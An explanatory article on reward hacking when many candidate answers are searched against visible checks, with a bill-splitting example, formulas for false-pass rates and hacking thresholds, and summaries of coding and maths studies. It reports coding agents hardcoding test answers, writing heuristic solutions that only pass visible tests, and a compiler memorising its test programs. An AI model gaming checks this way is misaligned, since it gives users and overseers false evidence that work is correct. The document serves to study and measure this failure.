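# Reward hacking when many candidates are searched against visible checks, on easy and hard tasks

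## How search against checks works and how it can go wrong

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measured reward while failing the task that the reward stands for. Most discussion of it concerns training, where a model, over many rounds, gradually produces more of whatever earns reward. But reward hacking can also happen without training. A system can generate many candidate answers to one question, score them with automatic checks and return whichever scores best. If the checks leave out a case that matters, the answer it returns may pass every check and still be wrong.

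Researchers call this test-time scaling because it uses extra computing power to produce answers, without changing the model. It is popular because it works. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that a small language model with extra search could beat a model about 14 times its size with the same total computation, at least on problems the small model already solved some of the time.

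### The parts of the system

The search starts with a model that generates candidates. A candidate is a complete or partial answer, such as a program or the first three lines of a calculation. A verifier then accepts, rejects or scores the candidates. Unit tests, which run a program on a fixed input and compare its output with the expected one, are verifiers, and so are proof checkers and models that grade answers. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) defines a verifier as a selection rule over candidates. The weakest verifier in its experiments accepts every candidate, which leaves the model's raw output unfiltered.

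A controller decides whether the search draws another candidate, refines an old one, runs a test, or stops. It is often a loop of a few lines, though some researchers train a small policy instead. The tests or scores that guide the search are called visible checks because the search has access to them, whether or not the model does. After the search, the final tests decide whether the chosen answer is acceptable. They are never used to guide the search.

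An outcome verifier scores only the finished answer, while a process verifier scores intermediate steps or partial work, so it can steer a search before the answer is finished. The survey *Trust but Verify!* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) explains that process verifiers are harder to train because labelling every step takes so much human work. A common workaround counts a step as correct if a model can get from there to the right final answer within a fixed number of tries, which is slightly different from the step being valid.

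Verifiers also differ in whether they return pass or fail or a graded score, such as a number between 0 and 1. When the result is pass or fail, many candidates tie and the search takes any of them. A graded score nearly always produces a single winner, which may have won because the verifier scored it too high.

Three kinds of search come up again and again:

- Best-of-N draws N candidates independently and returns the one with the highest score.
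- Beam search applies a process verifier along the way. With a budget of 16 it might draw 16 first steps, keep the 4 that score best, draw 4 continuations of each, and repeat until the answers are finished.
- Refinement works in sequence: the model revises its earlier attempt, often several times. Revision can do harm too. Snell and colleagues found that their revision model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so they still needed a verifier or a majority vote to pick a version from the chain.

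### What a pass is worth

The search relies on checks that are only stand-ins for what the user wants. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, calls tests, rubrics and reward models "proxies for intent, never the intent itself".

A program that gives the wrong output on a valid test is wrong, but one that passes every test may still have errors the tests didn't catch. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call an answer that passes "non-falsified". A non-falsified answer that is wrong is a false positive.

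The false-pass rate, f, is the chance that a wrong candidate passes the visible checks. It differs from the share of passing candidates that are wrong, which can be much larger. Xu and colleagues measured both for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, f was about 9%, and 21% of the passing programs were wrong. On TACO, a similar set, f was only slightly higher, at about 12%, but 64.5% of the passing programs were wrong.

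The difference comes mostly from the solve rate, p, which is the chance that a single candidate is correct. With 16 tries per problem, the model found a correct program for 41% of the CodeContests problems but only 14% of the TACO problems. Wrong candidates therefore made up a larger share of the TACO pool, and a larger share of the candidates that passed. How often a passing candidate is correct depends on both p and f, so a decent test suite can be a poor filter when the task is hard for the model and p is low. Some checks are poor filters to begin with. For example, when the same model looked for errors in its own olympiad maths answers, it flagged about one in eight of the wrong ones.

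### Splitting a bill

Suppose someone asks for a function that splits a bill. It takes a total and a number of people, and returns each person's share in dollars and cents, as evenly as possible, so that the shares add up to the total. The visible checks are 10 among 2 (expected answer: 5 each), 9 among 3 (3 each) and 8 among 4 (2 each). The search draws three candidates:

- The cent-counting program converts the total to cents, divides, and hands out any leftover cents one at a time. It is correct.
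- The rounding program divides the total and rounds each share to the nearest cent.
- The lookup program stores the three expected answers and returns an empty list for any other bill.

All three pass the visible checks. Every bill in those checks divides evenly, so rounding never changes the result, and a hundred more such bills would not expose the rounding program.

A final test splits 10 among 3. The cent-counting program returns 3.34, 3.33 and 3.33. The rounding program returns 3.33 three times, which adds up to 9.99, a penny short. The lookup program returns its empty list. Losing a penny this way is a familiar bug in real software. The documentation of the Money library for PHP quotes a 2002 book in which the programmer Martin Fowler and others warn that with rounding "it's easy to lose pennies".

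A standard way to put a number on this is the hacking gap: the pass rate on the visible checks minus the pass rate on the final tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, a benchmark of large programming tasks, write it as

Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the visible pass rate and s_test the final one. Add a second final test, 10 among 4, where the right answer is 2.50 each and rounding does no damage. The gap then tells the two wrong programs apart.

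| Candidate | Visible checks | 10 among 3 | 10 among 4 | Hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cent-counting | 3 of 3 | pass | pass | 0 points |
| Rounding | 3 of 3 | fail | pass | 50 points |
| Lookup | 3 of 3 | fail | fail | 100 points |

A more detailed score can miss the same problem. For example, a process verifier might award one point if the program runs, one if no share is negative, and one for each visible check the program passes. All three candidates would get 5 out of 5. When the verifier scores drafts, it can also rank the wrong one higher. A lookup program with no stored answers gets 2 points, because it runs and its empty list contains no negative share, and each stored answer adds a point. A half-written cent-counting program that doesn't run yet gets 0, so a beam search would drop it.

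Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where this kind of flaw can be measured exactly. Models had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, by naming the features that decided it. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so a computer can work out the true reasons. One verifier gave credit when the named features were enough to settle the decision and didn't penalize irrelevant ones, so an explanation that named every feature got full marks.

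They summarise a verifier by its selection error, which is the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher when their true quality differs, with a tie counting as half. The verifier that ignored padding had a selection error of 0.208. An outcome verifier that looked only at the allow-or-block decision had 0.504, about the same as a coin toss. The bill-splitting points do no better at separating the cent-counting and rounding programs, since both programs score 5.

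### Selection and deliberate shortcuts

The rounding program and the lookup program are both false positives, but they come about in different ways.

The rounding program is a case of selection. The model makes ordinary attempts, some of them are wrong, and the search keeps a wrong one that happens to pass. This can happen even when the model has no access to the checks. Drawing more candidates makes the pool more likely to contain a correct one, but it doesn't help the search identify it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) summarizes this as "Generation is not selection".

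The best evidence for selection in real test suites comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained small models on short Python tasks, rewarding them with the tasks' original tests, about 3 per task, and used a larger suite of about 105 tests per task for comparison. In the main experiment, 2,821 programs earned reward but failed the larger suite. Zhang audited all of them and found real bugs in about 48% (many of the others failed because of faults in the larger suite). The buggy programs looked like honest attempts, and a scan for signs of hacking found none. For 9 of the 11 most persistent errors, the same wrong output was at least as common among false positives sampled from the models before training as among those from after. The tests therefore seem to have selected mistakes that the models already made. The models were tiny by current standards and trained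 for only 400 steps, and Zhang does not claim that the result holds for larger models or longer training.

Rerunning a weak test suite also doesn't correct these errors, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. A second run will often correct a grader's mistakes if they are random.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) shows with robots that selection can do damage without any training. The system proposes N actions and executes the one with the highest predicted reward. In one group of safety tasks where the verifier had an error, raising N from 30 to 75 cut safe completions from 82% to 70%. That group was picked out because the effect was strong there, so the result gives little evidence of how often such drops occur.

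The lookup program is a deliberate shortcut, in which the model builds the candidate around the check instead of the task. To do this, it has to read or guess the checks. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and full access to the file of visible tests, but held some tests back. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4, a 2025 model) hardcoded answers in 2.1% of them. In another 20.7% it wrote what they call heuristic solutions, such as a program that handles small inputs properly and prints 0 for every large one. They also found counterparts of the rounding program, though only a handful. These were honest attempts that passed every visible test but failed a single held-back one because of an edge case or a slow method.

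It is not always clear whether heuristic solutions count as reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues class them as misaligned behaviour but stop short of calling them reward hacking. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call any pass that doesn't reflect the intended skill "unearned", and count it as a violation only if the record of the run shows that there was a concrete way around the task, that the agent knowingly chose to use it, and that this bore on the grade. Even with those criteria, two of the authors agreed on only 31 of 39 sample runs when they sorted them into legitimate, unearned and violation.

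The hacking gap doesn't distinguish deliberate exploits from honest mistakes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* notes that honest but buggy attempts can also produce a gap between a weak verifier and a strong one. In *SpecBench*, a C "compiler" that had memorised its test programs produced a gap of 97 points, but Zhao and colleagues found such exploits rare. Far more often, they found programs whose parts worked separately but failed together, and they do not regard these failures as deliberate.

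The distinction affects which remedies work. The optimization tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, use verifiers that generate fresh inputs at grading time, so stored answers are useless. Fresh bills would catch the lookup program almost at once. They would catch the rounding program only when a bill leaves a remainder, which happens two times in three for a random total split among three people. If every fresh bill were a whole number of dollars split between two people, the tests would never expose the rounding error. Telling the model not to cheat does nothing about the rounding program, because its error doesn't come from cheating.

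### What counts as a hard task

Some studies find the damage from reward hacking on easy tasks and others on hard ones. They use "hard" to mean at least three different things, so readers need to know which meaning each study uses before comparing results.

One measure of a question's difficulty is the solve rate, the share of a model's answers that are correct. Snell and colleagues calculated it from 2,048 answers to each maths question, then sorted the questions by solve rate into five equal groups. A question can therefore be hard for one model and easy for another. They found that this measure predicted the benefit of search better than human difficulty labels did. However, it requires the right answers, which nobody has in real use, so they substituted the average score from a learned verifier. If the verifier overrates wrong answers to a question, that question will look easier than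 it is.

Zhao and colleagues measure task length by code size, the number of lines in a reference solution. Their tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Code size is the same for every model, but longer tasks also have fewer visible tests per line. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines and the long ones 54 for 45,600, or roughly ten tests per thousand lines against one. A larger gap on long tasks could therefore reflect harder work, fewer tests per line, or both.

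The third measure is how much honest work a task takes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in simple games, such as a hidden file with the solution, and then made the games harder. They added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle in which each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and shuffled the tiles more in the 15-puzzle. Reading the hidden file takes no more effort in the harder versions, so the shortcut saves more work. Their third game, Wordle, fits this measure less well because they made it harder by allowing fewer guesses, which lowers the chance of winning without adding work. Since they planted the shortcuts, software can record each use automatically, but it also flags agents that open the hidden file only to look around.

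The bill-splitting function is easy if difficulty is measured by code size or by the work an honest solution takes. If difficulty is measured by solve rate, the function is easy for a model that nearly always counts cents and hard for one that nearly always rounds. So two studies could both be describing this function when one reports that wrong answers pass the checks on hard tasks and the other reports that they pass on easy tasks.

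## Drawing programs until one passes the unit tests

The simplest search against unit tests draws programs one at a time, runs the visible tests on each, and returns the first program that passes. If no program passes within the budget, it returns no answer.

### How often a passing program is correct

Assume for now that correct programs always pass. With a solve rate of p and a false-pass rate of f, one draw can then end in three ways:

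- The program is correct and passes, with probability p.
- The program is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The program is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

The search never returns a program that fails, so the chance that a returned program is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one wrong program in twenty passes the tests, so f = 0.05. On an easy task with p = 0.8, the formula puts the share of passing programs that are correct at 0.8 / 0.81, or 98.8%. On a hard task with p = 0.01, the share is 0.01 / 0.0595, or 16.8%. The tests are equally strict on both tasks, but on the hard one the model writes 99 wrong programs for every correct one, and about five of the 99 pass. As a rough rule, most passing programs are wrong once the solve rate drops below the false-pass rate.

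The number of draws, N, does not appear in the formula. Drawing more makes the search likelier to return something, but a passing program on a given task is no more trustworthy after 100 draws than after one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves a general version of this. In the simple case here, the chance of returning a correct program after up to N draws is

(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p + (1 − p)f

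The first factor is the formula above, which sets an upper limit on the product. The second is the chance that at least one program passes. The table applies this calculation to the hard task, and its last column assumes a workload with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks.

| Draws allowed | Hard task: correct | Hard task: wrong but passing | Hard task: no answer | Both kinds of task: wrong share of accepted answers |
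|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 7% |
| 10 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 27% |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | 0.2% | 42% |

The last column rises even though neither kind of task has changed. The first draw passes the tests on most of the easy tasks, so the tasks still without a passing program are mostly hard, and nearly all the passing programs that later draws add are for those tasks. The rise is steeper when we group programs by the draw on which the first pass came. In this mixture, a program that passes on the first draw is wrong 7% of the time, compared with 54% when the first pass comes on the third draw and 81% when it comes on the fifth.

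### What real test suites let through

A false-pass rate of 5% is realistic. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that 8.27% of incorrect solutions passed the original tests of its programming problems, averaged over problems, and that adding generated tests cut this to 2.11%. On a task with a solve rate of 1%, that improvement would raise the chance that a passing program is correct from 11% to only 32%.

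Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. In the same work, the generated tests lowered the pass rate of known correct solutions on 134 of 257 problems. Replacing p in the formula with the chance that a program is both correct and accepted accounts for this. If the tests in the example rejected half of all correct programs, the 16.8% on the hard task would fall to 9.2%.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, had three models write 10 programs for each of 1,253 competition problems. They ran the programs against tests from CodeContests, or tests built the same way where CodeContests had none. They then used the contests' own tests and online judges to determine which programs were correct. The table shows the share of passing programs that were correct, by the difficulty level the programming site Luogu assigns each problem.

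| Difficulty | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 92.6% | 90.0% | 99.5% |
| Level 2 | 63.9% | 76.5% | 94.8% |
| Level 3 | 39.3% | 56.4% | 86.7% |
| Level 4 and above | 10.8% | 24.1% | 57.7% |

The formula predicts this pattern, both down the columns as problems get harder and (with one small exception) across the rows as models get stronger. But the solve rate probably doesn't explain all of it. About 30% of the models' wrong programs failed because they were too slow, and small tests don't catch slow programs. If harder problems need more efficient methods, f also rises with difficulty. With the harder tests that the team generated, the 7B model's figure at the top level improved from 10.8% to 55.9%.

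### The first full study

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) carried out the first full study of this kind of search in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, with the original tests as the visible checks. They then used much larger extended test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to judge whether a program was really correct.

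The researchers collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. For Command Light, a weak model, they drew 1,000 per HumanEval task, because otherwise too many tasks would have had no passing program to study. The models ranged from early code generators such as CodeGen to GPT-4o. After removing tasks whose test suites looked faulty or contradicted each other, they had 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks left.

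With this many samples, they could directly estimate the ceiling, which is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited draws. For each task, they took the programs that passed the original tests and calculated the fraction that also passed the extended ones, then averaged these fractions over tasks. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relationship between ceiling and single-draw accuracy was nearly linear.

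If a strong model's single attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model cannot catch up by drawing more programs. On both benchmarks, several models fell short of GPT-4o for this reason.

Stroebl and colleagues also read through ten of the false positives, and most were ordinary bugs:

- A program that should return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers.
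- A program that sorts number words ("three one three") dropped the repeats.
- A program that filters and sorts a list of words stopped with an error when the list was empty. The extended tests expected an empty list back.
- A program that builds a string of numbers was correct but too slow on large inputs.

The empty-list case is debatable because the task descriptions often don't specify how to handle unusual inputs. The team expected such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike but didn't test this.

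More importantly, tasks with poor tests account for much of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks than on the full sets. The results therefore apply more to thin test suites than to unit tests in general.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that the false-pass rate f rises with model strength. On HumanEval, about 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, against 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding from Stroebl and colleagues because the two results measure different things. A strong model's wrong programs are nearly right, so a larger share of them pass, but it also writes far fewer of them. Suppose the strong model solves a task 90% of the time and the weak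 one 1% of the time. With those false-pass rates, 97% of the strong model's passing programs are correct, compared with 40% of the weak model's. A false-pass rate measured with one model is therefore a poor guide to another model's rate.

### The best number of draws when wrong answers have a cost

In practice a wrong answer is often worse than no answer, because someone may deploy the buggy program, but so far the two have counted the same. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct answer a value of 1 and no answer a value of 0, and subtracted a penalty for each false positive. They tried cost-benefit ratios (the penalty divided by the value of a correct answer) of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. For each HumanEval task they shuffled the 200 programs 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every possible limit on the number of draws.

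At a ratio of 4, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. At high enough ratios the best limit was zero, meaning the model should not attempt the tasks at all. These results assume that computation is free, and including its cost would only lower the limits.

A single task with known p and f would have no best number of draws. A passing program is worth returning when its chance of being correct is above C / (1 + C), where C is the cost-benefit ratio. At a ratio of 4, that threshold is 80%. On the easy task from the start of this section, a passing program has a 98.8% chance of being correct, so the search should continue until something passes. The chance is only 16.8% on the hard task, so the search should not start.

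A limit in between makes sense only because the system doesn't know which kind of task it has. Each failed draw is evidence that the task is hard. An appendix to the study models this with two types of task, using numbers measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval:

- 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87.
- 42% of tasks are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13.
- The false-pass rate is 0.25 for both.

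A drawn program fails the unit tests about 10% of the time on an easy task and about 65% of the time on a hard one. By Bayes' rule, one failure lowers the chance that the task is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. After two failures, the task is almost certainly hard, and only 37% of the programs that pass on hard tasks are correct.

With these numbers, the best limit is three draws if a wrong answer does 0.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The best limit is two draws if the harm equals the benefit, and one if the harm is double the benefit. If the harm is more than about 5 times the benefit, even the first draw does more harm than good on average.

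I wouldn't read "five or fewer" as a rule for other models.

The share of wrong answers rose steeply with extra draws for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families. For those families, the best limit on draws was much higher when wrong answers did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference, and they don't say which cost-benefit ratio fits any real use. Setting a separate limit for each task could work better than a single fixed limit, but it requires estimating difficulty without knowing the right answers.

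### Maths answers that took more attempts

The prediction that late passes are less trustworthy also applies outside programming. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it on maths problems in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They were studying how to pick training examples, but this experiment involved no training. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote up to eight answers per problem, and a verifier accepted an answer if its final result matched the reference. They sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get a mix of accepted and rejected answers. In the later two groups, every earlier attempt had failed.

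Three people with mathematics PhDs then rechecked 100 accepted answers from each group, without knowing which group each came from. Two language models judged 1,000 accepted answers per group. The table gives the share they found to be false positives.

| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
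| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could easily be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance. Both model judges show the same trend, though they caught far fewer of the errors. Only one mathematician read each answer, so we don't know how often two would have agreed.

These false positives differ somewhat from buggy programs, because their final results had already matched the reference. Most of the rejected answers presumably reached the right result by faulty reasoning, so many of them would be fine for someone who needs only the number. The 28% figure probably overstates the error rate on easy problems, because the first group leaves out the easiest ones, where both of the first two answers passed.

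Rao and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the verifier by replacing 20% of the reference answers with "0", so that only a wrong answer could match them. More draws gave Llama 3.1 8B more chances to match a corrupted reference, and the rate at which it did so rose from 4.3% with 2 draws per problem to 28.1% with 16.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise found a gap between automatic and manual grading at every number of draws tested. On AIME, a difficult American maths competition, general-purpose models produced more false positives than models specialised in maths.

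### More draws still give more correct answers

An obvious objection is that the search still comes out ahead. On the hard task in the example, 100 draws raise the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 17%. With pass-or-fail checks and independent draws, the formula guarantees that this chance never falls as N grows. (Graded scores carry no such guarantee, because the search then picks the top scorer instead of any passing candidate.)

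Recent results support the objection. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model sampled eight times with a 32-billion-parameter model sampled once. The paper used visible tests to pick one of the eight programs and held-out tests to check whether that program was correct.

| Benchmark | 7B model, eight draws | 32B model, one draw |
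|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench (tasks using software libraries) | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The smaller model also ran 1.3 to 5.9 times faster on the team's hardware. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong one, because here the smaller model's ceiling was high enough. A 3B model with eight draws still fell short of the 32B model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. On MBPP+, the 7B model got 83% of the benefit of 50 draws from the first four.

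*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that, over N draws, imperfect checks lower the success rate by at most N × f compared with checks that never pass a wrong program. This limit is lower for smaller budgets, which is why they do well. On the hard task, ten draws would find a correct program 9.6% of the time with perfect tests and 7.7% with the leaky tests. With 100 draws, the rates are 63% and 17%.

The objection holds, then, when a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. Benchmarks usually score this way. The system that Galanti and colleagues tested always returns a program, even if none passes, so a false positive does no extra harm. The objection also holds for a user who will check the result carefully anyway.

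It fails when the user could have done something useful with "no answer", such as asking a stronger model or a programmer. After one draw on the hard task, the user knows 94% of the time that the problem is unsolved. In 83% of cases, 100 draws leave the user with a wrong program that passed the tests. A final test kept out of the search could reject some of these programs, so the user would get "no answer" instead.

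All of this assumes that somebody has supplied tests. Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when a model writes them. Galanti and colleagues found that selection is harder with model-written tests. On BigCodeBench, a compressed 7B model with 50 draws reached 67.9% with the benchmark's visible tests but 53.5% with tests it wrote itself. Many correct and incorrect programs gave identical results on the model's tests, so no selection rule based on those results could separate them.

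In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of selection goes wrong. They drew 64 programs per task and used model-written tests to choose one. Selecting this way beat a single draw in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, but on 4% to 21% of tasks it returned a wrong program when a correct one was in the pool. Within the Qwen family, this happened less often with larger models. On HumanEval+, the rate was 12.4% for the 7B model and 4.7% for the 32B.

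They then added one misleading sentence to each task description without changing the task or the hidden tests. For the 32B model on HumanEval+, the rate rose from 4.7% to 12.0%. The models wrote fewer tests that could have exposed the false premise, so the programs and the tests tended to contain the same mistake.

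## Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates

Drawing more candidates can lower the chance of returning a correct answer when the checks give a graded score, because a new wrong candidate may score slightly higher than a correct one. Extra draws never lower that chance when the checks are pass-or-fail.

Drawing more candidates raises the highest score among both the correct ones and the wrong ones, and accuracy depends on which rises faster. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

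### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used best-of-N to pick the answer that a small model scored highest, and took the gold model's score as the measure of that answer's true quality.

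As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far best-of-N moves the output away from the model's usual answers, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold scores.

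Simple noise cannot explain the fall in quality. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), a higher score always means higher expected quality. Some of each gain in score is noise, so the answers improve less than the scores suggest, but they do not get worse on average. Gao and colleagues concluded that their reward models must also make errors of some other kind.

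*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the useful amount of search depends on the reward model's training data. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is d² from the formula above. Once K exceeds log M, further search adds risk without adding gain. Increasing the training data from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

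### When wrong answers vary more

For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation of the rise and fall. Suppose that the scores of correct answers follow one bell curve and the scores of wrong answers follow another. The highest of m draws from a bell curve with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ is roughly

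μ + σ√(2 log m)

The mean is a fixed amount, but the multiplier on the spread keeps growing with the number of draws. With few draws, the group with the higher average score tends to win. With enough draws, the group with the larger spread wins, even if its average is lower. This gives four patterns:

| Higher average score | Larger spread | Accuracy as N grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
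| Correct answers | Correct answers | Keeps rising | 18% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls | 71% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then recovers | 1% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Keeps falling | 10% |

The last column sorts real problems by the means and spreads that Yano and colleagues measured. It does not show how often accuracy actually dropped within a realistic number of draws.

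To estimate where the fall sets in, they set the highest correct score equal to the highest wrong score and solve for N:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4, n* is about 23. With a spread gap of 0.2, it is about 270,000. Both cases belong to the "rises, then falls" pattern, but only the first would cause trouble at an ordinary budget.

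This leading-order estimate gives the rough scale of the crossover, not the best number of draws. It also leaves out the solve rate, p. Among N draws, about Np are correct and N(1 − p) are wrong, so on a hard task the wrong answers get many more chances at a high score. The table below shows the exact accuracy for one example, where correct answers have a mean score of 1 with a spread of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 with a spread of 1.4.

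| Draws | Accuracy with a 50% solve rate | Accuracy with a 10% solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 14% |
| 8 | 67% | 18% |
| 100 | 56% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 6% |

Both columns peak at roughly 10 draws, well before n* = 23. With 100 draws and a 50% solve rate, the best correct answer scores about 3.2 on average and the best wrong answer about 3.1. With a 10% solve rate, the best of about 10 correct answers scores 2.5, and the best of about 90 wrong ones scores 3.5.

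The solve rate therefore has a large effect on accuracy, but the decline happens because very high scores are poor evidence of correctness. When the solve rate is 50%, about 70% of the candidates that score 2 are correct, compared with 22% of those that score 5.

### Real reward models and a stopping rule

Yano and colleagues tested these ideas on 2,878 pairs, each consisting of a maths or competitive programming problem and a model that generated 10,000 answers to it. Six reward models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, scored the answers. In the three settings with detailed statistics, all six gave correct answers a higher average score than wrong ones. For five of the six, scores were also more spread out among wrong answers than among correct ones in all three settings.

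Even so, more search usually raised overall accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, accuracy across all problems rose from 33.5% with 32 draws to 39.5% with 8,192. On the problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

One reason for the difference is that n* varies widely. Pythia-12B, an older language model, answered problems from the MATH set, and the RAMO reward model's average scores for those answers imply an n* of about 40. Scores from an Allen Institute for AI reward model had almost the same spread for the correct answers as for the wrong ones, so n* is far beyond any possible budget.

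In real use, nobody knows which answers are correct, so the team also designed a stopping rule that needs only the scores. As candidates arrive, the rule fits two overlapping bell curves to their scores and assumes that the curve with the higher mean contains the correct answers. If the lower curve has the larger spread, the rule calculates n* and stops the search after that many draws. It always allows at least 32 draws because the approximation is unreliable for small numbers.

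The rule reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. For the Skywork model's problem cases, accuracy with a budget of 8,192 draws was 8.6% with the rule and 4.9% without it, compared with 15.7% at 32 draws. Accuracy across all problems barely changed, and the search needed 28% fewer draws. Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of an earlier one, using RAMO's scores. At an average of 1,024 draws per problem, their rule reached 33.9% accuracy, while none of the earlier versions exceeded 32.2%. At 32 draws, the earlier versions did just as well.

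The rule depends on correct answers scoring higher on average, which was false in about 11% of cases. In most of these, wrong answers had both a higher mean score and a larger spread. The rule then never stops the search, even though every extra draw makes the result worse. In about 1% of cases, the rule could stop a search whose accuracy would later have recovered. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two means would reduce that share to 0.4%, but would miss some cases where stopping helps.

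Treating the scores as bell curves is also a simplification. On the Pythia answers, the Skywork model's scores for wrong answers passed a standard test for a bell curve on only 9% of problems. The general theory covers many other distributions, but the formula for n* and the stopping rule both rely on bell curves.

### Finding the turning point and hedging

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the same rise and fall without assuming bell curves. They replace each score with its percentile u, so that u = 0.95 means a higher score than 95% of the model's answers. If r(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, the expected quality of the answer that best-of-N returns is

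f(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) N u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the factor N u^(N−1) puts more weight on percentiles near 1, so the result depends increasingly on the very top of the score range.

For example, suppose that r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. Quality then rises with the score up to about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the top. The formula becomes

f(N) = N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 100)

Expected quality rises from 0.49 with one draw to 0.82 with 10, then falls to 0.49 with 100 and 0.09 with 1,000. The score is a good guide to quality for 95% of answers, but a large search almost always picks one of the other 5%.

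Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold. They show that a decline is inevitable when quality rises with the score at the bottom of the range and falls with it at the top. Other combinations of slopes produce the other three patterns in the earlier table. There is at most one turning point when quality has a single peak, as in the two examples above. Khalaf and colleagues claim this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad, because f(N) can rise and fall twice if quality peaks at both the 90th and the 99.99th percentile.

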